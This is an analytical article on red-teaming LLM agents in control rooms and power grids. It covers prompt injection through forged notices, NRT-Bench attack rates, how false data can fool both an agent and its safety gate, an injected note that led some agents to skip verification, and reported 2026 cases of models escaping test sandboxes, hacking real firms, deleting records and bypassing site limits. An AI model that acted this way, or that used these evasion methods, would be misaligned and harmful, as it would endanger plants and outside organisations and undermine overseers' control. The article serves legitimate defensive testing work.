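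Suppose a forged supplier notice says that a tank's standby pump must not run when the level is above 1.4 m. When the inlet valve jams, the agent looks up the pump, finds the notice and leaves the pump off. The plant trips, although the attacker never touched the control network.

Ignoring such instructions isn't safe either. A genuine maintenance note may include an instruction not to start the pump because a mechanic is working on it, and an agent that ignores the note could injure the mechanic. The agent should follow an instruction only if its source is authorized to give it, but an LLM receives all its sources in the same stream of text. It is therefore safer for software outside the model to check where each document came from.

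Testers should pair every forged notice with a similarly worded genuine one, because an agent that ignores both would resist every attack of this kind and still be dangerous.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker can see

A threat model states who attacks, by what route, with what knowledge, and which attacks the test leaves out. Lee and colleagues, who built the simulated nuclear control room NRT-Bench, give one that testers can adapt to other plants. It has four channels:

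| Channel | Attacker | What the agents receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | An outsider | Regulatory notices, public inquiries, work requests |
| B | Someone posing as an employee | Messages from supposed managers or maintenance staff |
| C | Someone who has compromised a supplier | Vendor advisories, draft changes to procedures |
| D | Someone who controls an auxiliary agent | Output that the operators may consult |

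Every channel has a signature field, which the software can compare with a list of approved senders. The attackers don't know a valid signature but may try to forge one.

After each message, the attacker learns whether a check blocked it, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function changed, and sees short excerpts of the agents' replies. That is more than most outsiders would know about a real plant. A second mode, which Lee and colleagues have not yet run, reveals the full plant state and the reason for every block. It is meant to show how much a very well-informed attacker could achieve.

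The threat model leaves out physical access, genuine operator accounts, direct use of the control console, and attacks on the company that hosts the LLM. None of the channels carries sensor readings, so the attackers can't falsify those either. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of persuasion, but they narrow where its results apply. The intruders at the Norwegian dam got in through a control screen, so even an agent that resisted every message in NRT-Bench would not have stopped them.

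A plant owner should base the list of channels on the agent's actual inputs. If the agent reads email, contractor reports or the shift logbook, each needs its own attacks.

### A control room staffed by language models

NRT-Bench, published in June 2026, has five agents run the simulated power station. A senior reactor operator has final command. A reactor operator and a turbine operator each run one side of the plant, a field operator performs minor actions, and a safety adviser reviews decisions independently. In each run, a single LLM plays all five roles.

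Ordinary software assigns every proposed action an authority level, based on the type of action, the equipment's importance to safety, and whether the plant is in a normal, abnormal or emergency state. A major adjustment to a safety system needs level 3 in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency. The agents can't set the level themselves, so an attacker gains nothing by getting them to describe a serious action as routine. The software always refuses some actions, such as bypassing a safety system. In its guidance, CISA lists bypassed safety processes among its main concerns about AI in OT.

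Harm means the loss of one of six safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the reactor core
- removal of heat from the plant
- integrity of the reactor's coolant circuit
- integrity of the containment building
- control of radioactivity

Software recalculates each function from the plant's state at every step and labels it intact, degraded or lost. The run ends as soon as a function is lost, and the log shows which message led to the loss. The attack success rate is the share of runs that end with a lost function, so degraded functions don't count.

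The attacker in the main experiment was another LLM, which wrote up to ten messages per session and read a summary of the effect after each one. It attacked two small commercial models in 574 valid sessions each. Its messages followed four broad approaches:

| Approach | Success against GPT-5.4 mini | Success against Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming false authority | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Building up gradually to a harmful request | 29.2% | 50.3% |
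| Creating false urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
| Extracting or exploiting the agents' hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% |

Almost all the successful attacks needed three messages or fewer.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. In one group of sessions, the attacker tried to get the agents to silence an alarm that the software never lets anyone silence. The GPT team still lost a safety function in 17.2 percent of these sessions and the Claude team in 42.2 percent. The attacker's messages may have led the agents to take some other harmful action, or the agents may have lost the function without any help. Half of the configurations also include a coolant leak, which degrades a safety function by itself. Interpreting the success rates therefore requires comparing them with the same team's results in the same scenarios without an attacker. Lee and colleagues record unsafe actions without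 an attacker as a separate baseline, but don't subtract this baseline from the attack success rate.

### The same 149 sessions against four models

An attacker that improvises may have better luck against one model than another, so Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models with the attacker's messages unchanged. They added two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B.

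| Model | Sessions that ended in the loss of a safety function | Sessions that beat only this model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |

Fifty attack sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap, and suggest that a panel of different models, in which any member can veto an action, could block all 50 attacks.

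Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed independently at its own rate, the expected number of sessions that beat at least one would be

149 × (1 − 0.886 × 0.913 × 0.879 × 0.886) ≈ 55

and the expected number that beat all four would be 0.02. Thirteen sessions beat more than one model, compared with about nine expected by chance. The results therefore don't show that one model is strong where another is weak. Each model faced each session only once, and LLM output varies, so four replays against a single model might look similar. Testers could find out by running them.

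A few of the differences may still be real. Gemma lost a safety function in 7 of the 18 sessions aimed at masking a pressure alarm, compared with 1 of the same 18 for GPT-5.4 mini. But with nine such groups of sessions and four models, some large gaps are likely to appear by chance.

A panel could help even if the failures are merely independent, because four models would rarely fail together. Lee and colleagues call their figure an upper bound. A real attacker could write messages to fool the whole panel, and four models take longer to agree than one takes to decide. A veto can also do harm during a coolant leak, when the team has to authorise emergency coolant injection and one mistaken panel member could block it.

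### Why a fixed set of attacks can mislead

The two models that faced both kinds of attack did much better in the replay, and they changed places:

| Model | Attacks generated afresh | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |

One likely reason is that a recorded attacker can't react to the second model's replies. For example, the attacker's next message may build on the first model's agreement to a small request. If the second model refused that request, the message makes little sense, and a live attacker would have written something else.

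The recorded sessions also differ from the fresh ones in ways unrelated to adaptation. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages. Since a session ends when the attack succeeds, this would have removed every attack that worked within two messages, and most successful attacks were quick. The filtering also left no sessions from one of the eight configurations. Some recorded attacks were written against one particular model and may suit its weaknesses. The drop from 37.5 to 8.7 percent therefore can't be used to measure how much adaptation helps an attacker.

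The two models are only four sessions apart in the replay, which could easily be chance, so the reversal in rank is weak evidence. The gap under fresh attack is too large for chance to explain easily. A buyer who saw only the replay might choose Claude Haiku 4.5, although the larger experiment suggests that it is easier to manipulate than the other model.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful when a supplier updates the model, because the owner can easily replay them and see whether any now succeed. But an agent may resist known messages because it was trained on them, and attackers will learn methods that the set doesn't include. Before an agent gets more authority, the red team should develop new attacks and try them on that agent with the model, instructions and tools it will have in service.

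### Guardrails that depend on the model

NRT-Bench has ten optional guardrails, which are software checks between the attacker and the plant. They include requiring a second person to agree to serious actions, checking each sender's signature, and requiring a procedure to be cited. Lee and colleagues compared runs with no guardrails to runs with all ten, both with and without the safety adviser. The figures are attack success rates under fresh attack.

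| Plant at the start | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, none → all ten | Claude Haiku 4.5, none → all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All sessions | | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

Overall, the guardrails helped GPT-5.4 mini and slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails react only to output in a recognisable form, such as an action request or a cited procedure. Claude more often put its harmful responses in ordinary prose, which the guardrails didn't detect. They haven't tested this explanation.

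If it is right, the remedy is to make equipment accept only complete, structured commands, so that a sentence in a message can never move a valve. Every command that can affect the plant then passes through the action gate, whichever model wrote it.

The adviser's effect depends more directly on the model, because the adviser is itself an LLM. With all the guardrails on and the plant in normal operation, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate against GPT from 20.8 to 1.4 percent but raised it against Claude from 33.3 to 43.1 percent. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the GPT adviser rejected. A message that deceives the operator may also deceive an adviser built on the same model.

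However, the evidence that these defences made Claude more vulnerable is weak. Each configuration had 72 sessions per model, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could be due to chance. In the other three configurations, attacks on Claude succeeded less often with the adviser. The contrast between the two models in the top row is larger, but it is the most extreme of several comparisons, and Lee and colleagues caution that it rests on one configuration and one random seed.

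The experiment gives owners good reason to test a guardrail with the model it will protect. A supplier that advertises a reduction in successful attacks should name the model used in the test, and the owner should repeat the test when that model changes. The experiment's attack success rates don't transfer to a real control room, because the simulated plant is too simple, all the models are small, and newer ones have since replaced them.

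### A shared testbed for energy companies

Most utilities don't have a red team that knows how to attack AI models. In April 2026 the US government and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a shared platform for such testing. It evaluates models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

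Users upload a model and choose from a range of adversarial tests. The tests estimate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, whether it exposes sensitive data, and how it performs when something else has failed or an attacker has compromised it. A utility can run the same tests on every candidate model to see which is more robust and by how much. The announcement describes these functions but gives no results.

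Equal conditions make the comparison fair, but they bring back the weakness of fixed attacks. When the U.S. Department of Energy extended Mjölnir to LLMs and agents with the Stormbreaker testbed three months later, it warned that a static set of challenges can fail to measure how an AI system will perform in a changing operational setting. An uploaded model also lacks the documents, tools and approval rules it would have in the plant, and attackers can exploit any of these.

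The US energy laboratory NLR, formerly NREL, has a platform that can connect emulated energy systems to real devices. Its cyber range, an isolated network for practising attacks and defences, supports red-team tests of AI models, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*. Testers can use such a range to check whether a manipulated model affects the equipment around it.

### Attackers who use AI

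Obscurity used to give industrial systems some protection, because attackers needed specialist knowledge of the equipment and the effort deterred many of them. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say AI is lowering that barrier.

Tests published in October 2026 by Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, support this. In an isolated laboratory, AI models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They met every objective in eight scenarios. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that in one case the models needed just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the control network. The PLCBench experiments by Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion.

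Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this result, since in September it released a report on AI attackers together with a product to defend against them (Booz Allen, 2026). A success in a laboratory also doesn't show how often the attack would work in a plant with alert staff. Still, a red team only needs to know what attackers can plausibly do, and it would be unwise to assume that the attacker is a human writing a few messages by hand.

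The choice of AI attacker can change the result of a test. Booz Allen (2026) ranks models in its Cyber Weapon Index, which measures how well they find software flaws and break into a controlled network. The company repeats the runs and verifies each result from network traffic and system logs. In the October update, Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control in every attempt. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because the testers lacked special authorisation from the providers. A red team that used either of these two would report few successes because the model refused, even if the defence was weak. Real attackers can avoid such refusals by running capable models such as GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers.

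An attacker's success also depends on its other tools. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points in the September index and came 15th of 18, while the leader scored 80. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive attack software then closed the gap between weak and strong models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) warns that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The index covers attacks on ordinary computer networks, not attempts to talk an agent into a mistake, but the same caution applies to both. NRT-Bench used one attacking model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

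AI also makes repeated attempts cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Attacks on GPT-5.4 mini in normal operation, with the adviser and all ten guardrails, succeeded 1.4 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 11.4 percent, 20 attempts give a 91 percent chance. These figures assume that nobody notices the failed attempts, so the test should also record how soon the operators or the software raise an alarm. A success rate of one in 70 may be acceptable if the plant blocks the sender after three attempts.

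### When the red team fails

Scripted scenarios cover only the failures that engineers thought of. A red team can discover that a blocked request works through another channel, or that two messages that are harmless separately can together make the agent stop a pump. It can also find mistakes in the test's assumptions, such as the belief that outsiders can't edit a document store. One confirmed success proves that a weakness exists. The testers can then add the attack to their scripts and replay it after each repair, along with variations, because the developers may have blocked only the exact wording.

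Failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is secure. If the agent handles 150 randomly chosen faults without failing, a tester can put an upper bound of 2 percent on its failure rate. With 150 failed attacks, the same bound holds only for further attacks of the same kind by the same red team. The next attacker may have a better model, more time or a stolen manual, and will not choose messages at random. Two weeks of work by three people therefore provide little evidence about what a determined group could do in a year.

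Testers can make a failed attempt more informative by planting known weaknesses in the simulation, without telling the red team, and checking how many it finds. Suppose the team finds 6 of 10 planted weaknesses and 3 that nobody knew about. If the real weaknesses are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 3 / 0.6 = 5 of them, so about 2 remain. If the team finds none of the ten, the result is mostly evidence about the team's ability rather than the agent's security. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't cover kinds of weakness that the testers never thought to plant.

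It also helps to give the red team more information than a real attacker would have, such as the agent's instructions, the guardrail settings and the full plant state. If skilled attackers fail even with this information, equally skilled attackers without it will probably fail too. The test report should list the channels, models and tools used, the hours spent and the number of attempts. It should also show when each successful attack occurred, because a red team that was still finding weaknesses at the end of the test would probably have found more with extra time.

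## False data that deceives the agent and its checker together

An attacker can deceive an agent by falsifying the measurements it reads, without sending it any messages. An action gate gives little protection if it reads the same measurements. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.3 m low and the agent proposes a new setpoint of 2.2 m. The gate's model predicts that the level will settle at 2.2 m, safely below the trip at 2.4 m, so the gate approves the change. The agent and the gate have both worked correctly from the same false reading, but as the PLC fills the tank toward a reading of 2.2 m, the true level reaches 2.4 m and the plant trips.

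*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026; not the Xia who wrote the Stuttgart dissertation) calls this a shared-evidence failure. It threatens a common design in which the agent proposes an action and a physics-based gate predicts the result and decides whether to allow it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), for example, states that such a gate's guarantee doesn't cover incorrect measurements or an outdated map of the network.

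Many simulated tests can't reveal the problem. OperAItor's digital twin started from the hidden true state, and in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) the simulated reactor serves as its own twin. Both designs guarantee that the checker starts from the correct state.

### Failures with a common cause

Safety engineers have long worried about backups that fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that the field has no single accepted definition of a common cause failure. The nuclear industry defines it as two or more components being faulty at almost the same time as a direct result of a shared cause.

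Engineers often describe the problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each of two level sensors is faulty 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, both are faulty 0.01 percent of the time. With a beta factor of 15 percent, the figure is

0.15 × 0.01 + (0.85 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16 percent, which is 16 times as much. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a more reliable second sensor would help little unless it also removed the shared cause.

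In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. For instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they recommend assuming that 15 percent of failures are common-cause failures, where an industry handbook had assumed 6 percent. Because of such failures, Norwegian petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers.

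Software has the same weakness. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of a million tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Several students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line.

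In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't remove the overlap. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

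A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

These programs received correct data. But an agent and a gate that share a false reading would both go wrong even if neither had a programming error, so using a second model or rewriting the gate would not fix the problem.

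### How false data passes a consistency test

Grid operators check their measurements against one another with a program called a state estimator, which uses a model of the network to find the flows and voltages that best fit all the readings. A residual is the difference between a reading and the value the best fit predicts. Large residuals suggest that a meter is wrong.

Suppose a power line splits into branches A and B, with one meter on the line and one on each branch. In the network equation, the inflow equals the flow through A plus the flow through B. All figures are in megawatts, and the estimator weights the three meters equally.

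| Readings | Inflow | A | B | Best fit for A and B | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 and 4 | 0 |
| One false | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Two false, but consistent | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the readings contradict each other, and the residual reveals the problem. In the third, the readings fit a possible network but not the real one, so the residual is as small as with genuine data, even though the estimate for branch A is half the true value.

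Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the general condition for a linear model of the grid. Let H be the matrix that converts a state of the network into the readings it would produce. If z is the list of true readings and x̂ the best fit, the residuals are z − Hx̂. False data a goes unnoticed if

a = Hc

for some change of state c. In words, the changes to the readings must be the ones that a real change in the grid would have caused. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals become

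z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before.

To meet this condition exactly, the attacker must know the current layout of the network and alter every meter that the change c would affect. Liu and colleagues consider both difficult because the layout changes often and many meters are inside guarded substations.

On a local grid with many solar systems, the second obstacle is easier to overcome. The systems' readings often pass through their manufacturers' cloud services, and Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. Few other meters overlap with these readings, so in Xia's estimator, changing a solar system's reported output by 100 kW typically changes the residual for that reading by only about 1 kW. The false data doesn't need to fit the equations perfectly, because ordinary meter noise hides the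 misfit.

### A grid with a hidden true state

Xia measured how often such data causes a gate to err by simulating a standard test network with 123 connection points, or buses, and adding 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. Voltage had to stay between 95 and 105 percent of its nominal value. The simulation contained a hidden true grid and a separate operator's model, which was built from records and fed by telemetry.

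Each case was a request to export more power from two to five solar systems whose output the operator had limited. Exporting more raises the voltage. Xia set the size of each request so that the true voltage would end either just above the limit, at 105.05 to 106.5 percent, or just below it, at 104 to 104.95 percent. There were 1,654 requests, some with false data or errors in the records and some without.

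The ordinary gate ran the residual tests, predicted the voltage after the change, and approved the request if the predicted voltage was within the limit. Without an attack, it worked well, approving 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejecting 3 percent of safe ones.

Xia's new gate applies two more checks to any request the ordinary gate has approved. It reads four customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel that the attacker doesn't control, and adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading. Suppose false telemetry puts the voltage at one location at 103.5 percent, and the predicted rise is 1 percentage point. The ordinary gate predicts 104.5 percent and approves the request. If the smart meter there reads 104.5 percent, the new gate predicts 105.5 percent and rejects it.

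The second check is a trial step. The gate releases a quarter or a half of the requested power and compares the change at the meters with the predicted change. If any check fails, the request goes to a human operator.

Xia then let an attacker falsify all the solar telemetry and shape the data to fit the network equations as closely as possible.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
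|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| With a safety margin of 0.5 points | 71% | 51% |
| With a safety margin of 1 point | 22% | 100% |
| Reads the solar voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adds the predicted rise to smart-meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with the trial step (the new gate) | 3.1% | 22% |

The attack's largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically about half a percent. Safety margins helped little because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Rereading the same channel only returned the same false values.

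Smart meters helped much less when the gate only compared their readings with the estimate. A meter can be wrong by 0.3 percent, so the attacker can hide a small falsification at the few points that matter. The new gate avoids this by leaving the estimated voltage out of its calculation.

The choice of meters also matters. The gate reads the meters where it predicts the largest voltage rise, because the rise depends mainly on the request. When Xia instead chose the points with the highest estimated voltage, the attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point and keep the gate from reading the meter there. Unsafe approvals then rose from 3.2 to 15 percent.

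The attack results come from 147 unsafe requests, so the new gate's true rate of approving such requests could plausibly be between 1.3 and 7.3 percent. The new gate approved none of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point, while the ordinary gate approved 83 percent of them.

The gate rejected 22 percent of safe requests in a test where every safe request lay within one point of the limit. With the meter check alone, it rejected 56 percent of those within a quarter of a point and only 1 percent of those more than three quarters of a point away. If most real requests are further from the limit, the gate will reject a much smaller share of safe ones. The delay may be a greater obstacle, since reading a smart meter on demand takes minutes.

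### Why the estimator wasted the same readings

Xia compared a direct check of extra meter readings with the state estimator, where a grid engineer might naturally put them because it exists to combine evidence. Xia gave both methods the same four readings and set each to reject about 10 percent of safe requests in a set of development cases. On other cases, the direct check approved 8.4 percent of unsafe requests under attack, and the estimator approved 31.9 percent.

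The estimator weights readings by their expected accuracy, and nothing marked the false solar data as inaccurate. Suppose five false readings put the voltage at 103.5 percent and one uncompromised meter of similar accuracy reads 104.5. The weighted average is about 103.7 percent. With a rise of 1 point, the estimator predicts 104.7 percent and approves a request that it would have rejected based on the uncompromised meter alone. In the experiment, the four smart meters typically moved the estimate only 16 percent of the way back to the true value.

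Even with 16 meters, the estimator still approved 15 percent of unsafe requests, about as many as the direct check did with a single meter.

Giving all solar telemetry a far lower weight in the estimator worked much better. The estimator then approved 10.4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct check. But this requires the operator to decide in advance which channel is suspect. The estimator also did better than the direct check in some conditions, notably when the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the systems making the request, because enough accurate readings remained to outweigh the false ones.

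### Attacks designed for the new gate

In these tests, the attacker had prepared the false data to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker the new gate's design and settings, including which meters the gate would read, but not the values they would show. For each request, the attacker chose the most promising of 18 candidate attacks. Xia fixed the procedure before generating 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

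The new gate approved 87 percent of the unsafe requests.

The gate no longer relied on the estimated voltage, but its predicted voltage rise was still flawed because it calculated that rise from the solar systems' reported output. Suppose a 100 kW system is producing 20 kW and the gate receives a request to raise it to full power. The true increase would be 80 kW. If false telemetry shows the system already producing 95 kW, the gate calculates an increase of only 5 kW and predicts almost no voltage rise. The trial step didn't catch the error either.

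Xia repaired the gate by calculating the rise from the output limit that the operator had last set. The operator already knows this number, so the calculation needs no telemetry. When there was no attack, the repair made almost no difference to the predictions.

When the attacker tried again, the repaired gate approved 20 percent of unsafe requests, up from 11 percent with data chosen to beat the ordinary gate. Distorted telemetry could still shift the predicted rise a little, because some equipment adjusts itself to the voltage. The estimator with smart meters approved 78 percent of unsafe requests, and the version that treated solar data as unreliable approved 36 percent.

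A test using only old attacks would have given a figure of just 3.1 percent, because those attacks were aimed at the gate's predecessor. The 20 percent figure applies only to an attacker with these 18 candidates.

Testers can look for other flaws like this one by listing every number the gate uses to decide, noting who could alter it, and then falsifying each source in turn. The list for the tank's gate would include the level, the inflow, the floor area and the trip limit. A separate level sensor protects only the level. If the predicted level also depends on a flow meter that the attacker controls, the gate has the same kind of weakness as Xia's.

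### Innocent errors in the records

Shared evidence can also be wrong without an attacker. Local grids carry power on three separate phases, and most homes and small solar installations connect to only one. If the records list a solar installation on the wrong phase, the operator's model shows the voltage rising on that phase instead of the correct one.

Utility records often list customers on the wrong phase. Blakely, Reno and Feng (2019), in *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Time Series*, compared smart-meter voltages, which tend to rise and fall together for customers on the same phase. They estimated that about 9, 16 and 18 percent of customers on three real feeders had the wrong phase label. The utility had spent the most time correcting labels on the first feeder. Reno and Blakely (2023), in *Distribution System Model Calibration for GMLC 3.3.3*,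 note that repairs, storms and new buildings keep changing the network, so a corrected record may not stay correct.

Xia introduced six kinds of error into the operator's records and settings. These are the shares of unsafe requests that each gate approved:

| Error | Ordinary gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Wrong electrical resistance and reactance for a line | 24% | 10% |
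| Automatic voltage control off, but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator one step higher than reported | 14% | 1% |
| Capacitor bank on, but recorded as off | 0% | 0% |
| Section of the grid connected to a different line | 0% | 0% |

The residual tests caught the last two errors, which are large. The ordinary gate then also rejected 57 percent of safe requests under the capacitor error and all of them under the connection error, and would have continued to do so until someone corrected the records.

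The wrong phase label is the hardest case because the smart meters don't provide an independent check on it. The operator uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on, so one mistake makes both the model and the check wrong. Checking against the meter readings alone still let through 28 percent of unsafe requests. The trial step, which had been useless against false telemetry, helped here because it compares the model's prediction with what the grid actually does.

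Whether a checker's data source is independent therefore depends on the threat. The smart meters are independent of an attacker who has broken into a solar company's cloud service, but not of a clerk's typing mistake. The solar systems' own telemetry is independent of the typing mistake but not of the attacker. A test should include both kinds of error, and anyone who reports that a checker is independent should specify which threats it is independent of.

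### What the agents did with the evidence

The requests described so far could have come from any source. Xia then had LLM agents handle the requests, using Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The agents could run the estimator, predict the effect of an action, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of the release. They could then approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or escalate it. Each tool labelled its output with its data source. The 1,500 runs covered 150 cases and cost $61.

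The agents caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with false data, as long as nobody tried to talk them out of checking the data. Xia had expected them to fail as often as the ordinary gate, because they saw the same false estimate. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack. Without any gate, however, the agents read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of runs, though nobody had told them to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

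Because they were cautious, they released only 68 to 76 percent of the requested power in safe cases without false data, while the simple script behind the new gate released 96 percent.

Xia also tried to switch off the checks with a prompt injection, a note from the company that manages the solar systems saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all beside the solar systems and none where the model predicted the largest rise. The note did not change Opus's behavior.

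| Unsafe requests that led to a violation | Trusting script | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data and the note, no gate | 29 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Wrong phase, no gate | 13 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Wrong phase, new gate enforced | 2 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

Writing the gate's rules into the agents' instructions was no substitute for enforcing them. When the phase labels were wrong, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from zero to two. These changes could easily be due to chance. However, a script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations, which suggests that rules simple enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

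When applied to the decisions the agents had made without those rules, the new gate removed seven violations across the three models and added none. The agents may have failed to check when they should have, or they may have checked badly. To find out which, Xia ran another experiment that gave Haiku and Sonnet the repaired gate as a tool. In half the runs, they could choose whether to use it. In the other half, the simulated grid accepted an approval only if the gate had verified that exact plan.

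Haiku used the gate in 93 percent of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them, even when the note discouraged it. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations. Haiku committed 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet committed 11 and 14. These differences could be due to chance. In nearly every violation, the agent had submitted its plan to the gate, which had wrongly approved it.

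Almost all of these misses involved wrong phase labels. The size of the trial step also seems to have mattered. Of the 135 plans that the gate approved after releasing a quarter of the power, 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 it approved after releasing half. Part of this gap probably arises because the gate takes the smaller step in harder cases, when the voltage is already close to the limit. But a small step also produces a small change, which is hard to distinguish from meter noise.

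For these two models, a better checker would therefore have prevented more harm than a stricter rule about using it. The rule would still matter if the owner switched to a model that checks less diligently. A script that never consulted the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it also released no power. The experiments cover one family of models, and the attackers didn't adapt their data to the agents' checks.

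## Isolation of the test and the agent's belief that it is in one

A simulated test is safe only if the agent's commands can't reach anything outside the simulation. In 2026 several AI laboratories discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to hack a practice target. None of these tests involved an agent running a plant, but a similar failure of isolation could connect a test rig to a live controller. Some of the models also continued after seeing good evidence that their surroundings were real, which makes it harder to predict an agent's behaviour in a plant from its behaviour in a simulation.

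### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left Claude with access to the internet. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

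The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. One of Meta's models broke into an outside service after an error by Irregular gave it internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test Irregular ran in May. Google said the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in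 first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). A plant owner who buys a ready-made test environment can likewise inherit its faults.

Isolation can also fail without a configuration error. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its test agents access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

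In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

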